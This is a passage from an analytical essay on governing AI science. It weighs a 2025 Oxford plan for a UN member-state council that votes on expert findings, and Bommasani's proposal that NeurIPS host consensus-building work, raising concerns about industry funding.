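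In the 2025 Oxford advice on how to organise the UN's own work, Morse and colleagues proposed a council of 40 member states above the expert committee. Four working groups below the committee would cover capabilities and risks, effects on society, access to AI, and sustainable development. Morse and colleagues expected governments to take more notice of a report if they had approved it. They chose voting over the IPCC's consensus rule because an annual report could not wait for everyone to agree.

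Under that plan, 27 governments could have changed a finding against the scientists' wishes. A safer plan would have let the council add comments but not change the experts' text.

Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, to take on the task of reaching consensus. He argues that the Safety Report is good at summarising evidence but was not set up to help researchers resolve their disagreements. He suggests starting with small trials. NeurIPS could set up a year-round working group, accept papers that try to reconcile conflicting evidence, and hold debates and survey researchers before and after them.

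He considers the objections that policy is not the conference's job and that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people with opposing views can still agree on how to measure something. This is persuasive for narrow technical questions but less so for extinction, since organised debate in 2023 did little to reduce disagreement.

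A more serious problem is that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for funding, as Bommasani acknowledges. Casper and colleagues report that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organisations by papers accepted in 2023. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this with rules like those it uses for reviewing papers, which stop people from judging their colleagues' work. But such rules would not help if most participants' employers wanted the same answer, such as a high threshold for regulation. The conference also attracts far more computer scientists than economists or public officials, so it is poorly placed to judge costs.

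Surveys by NeurIPS would still be cheap and useful. The conference could ask researchers which safety tests they trust, publish separate results for those with and without industry ties, and pass the results to the Safety Report and the UN panel.
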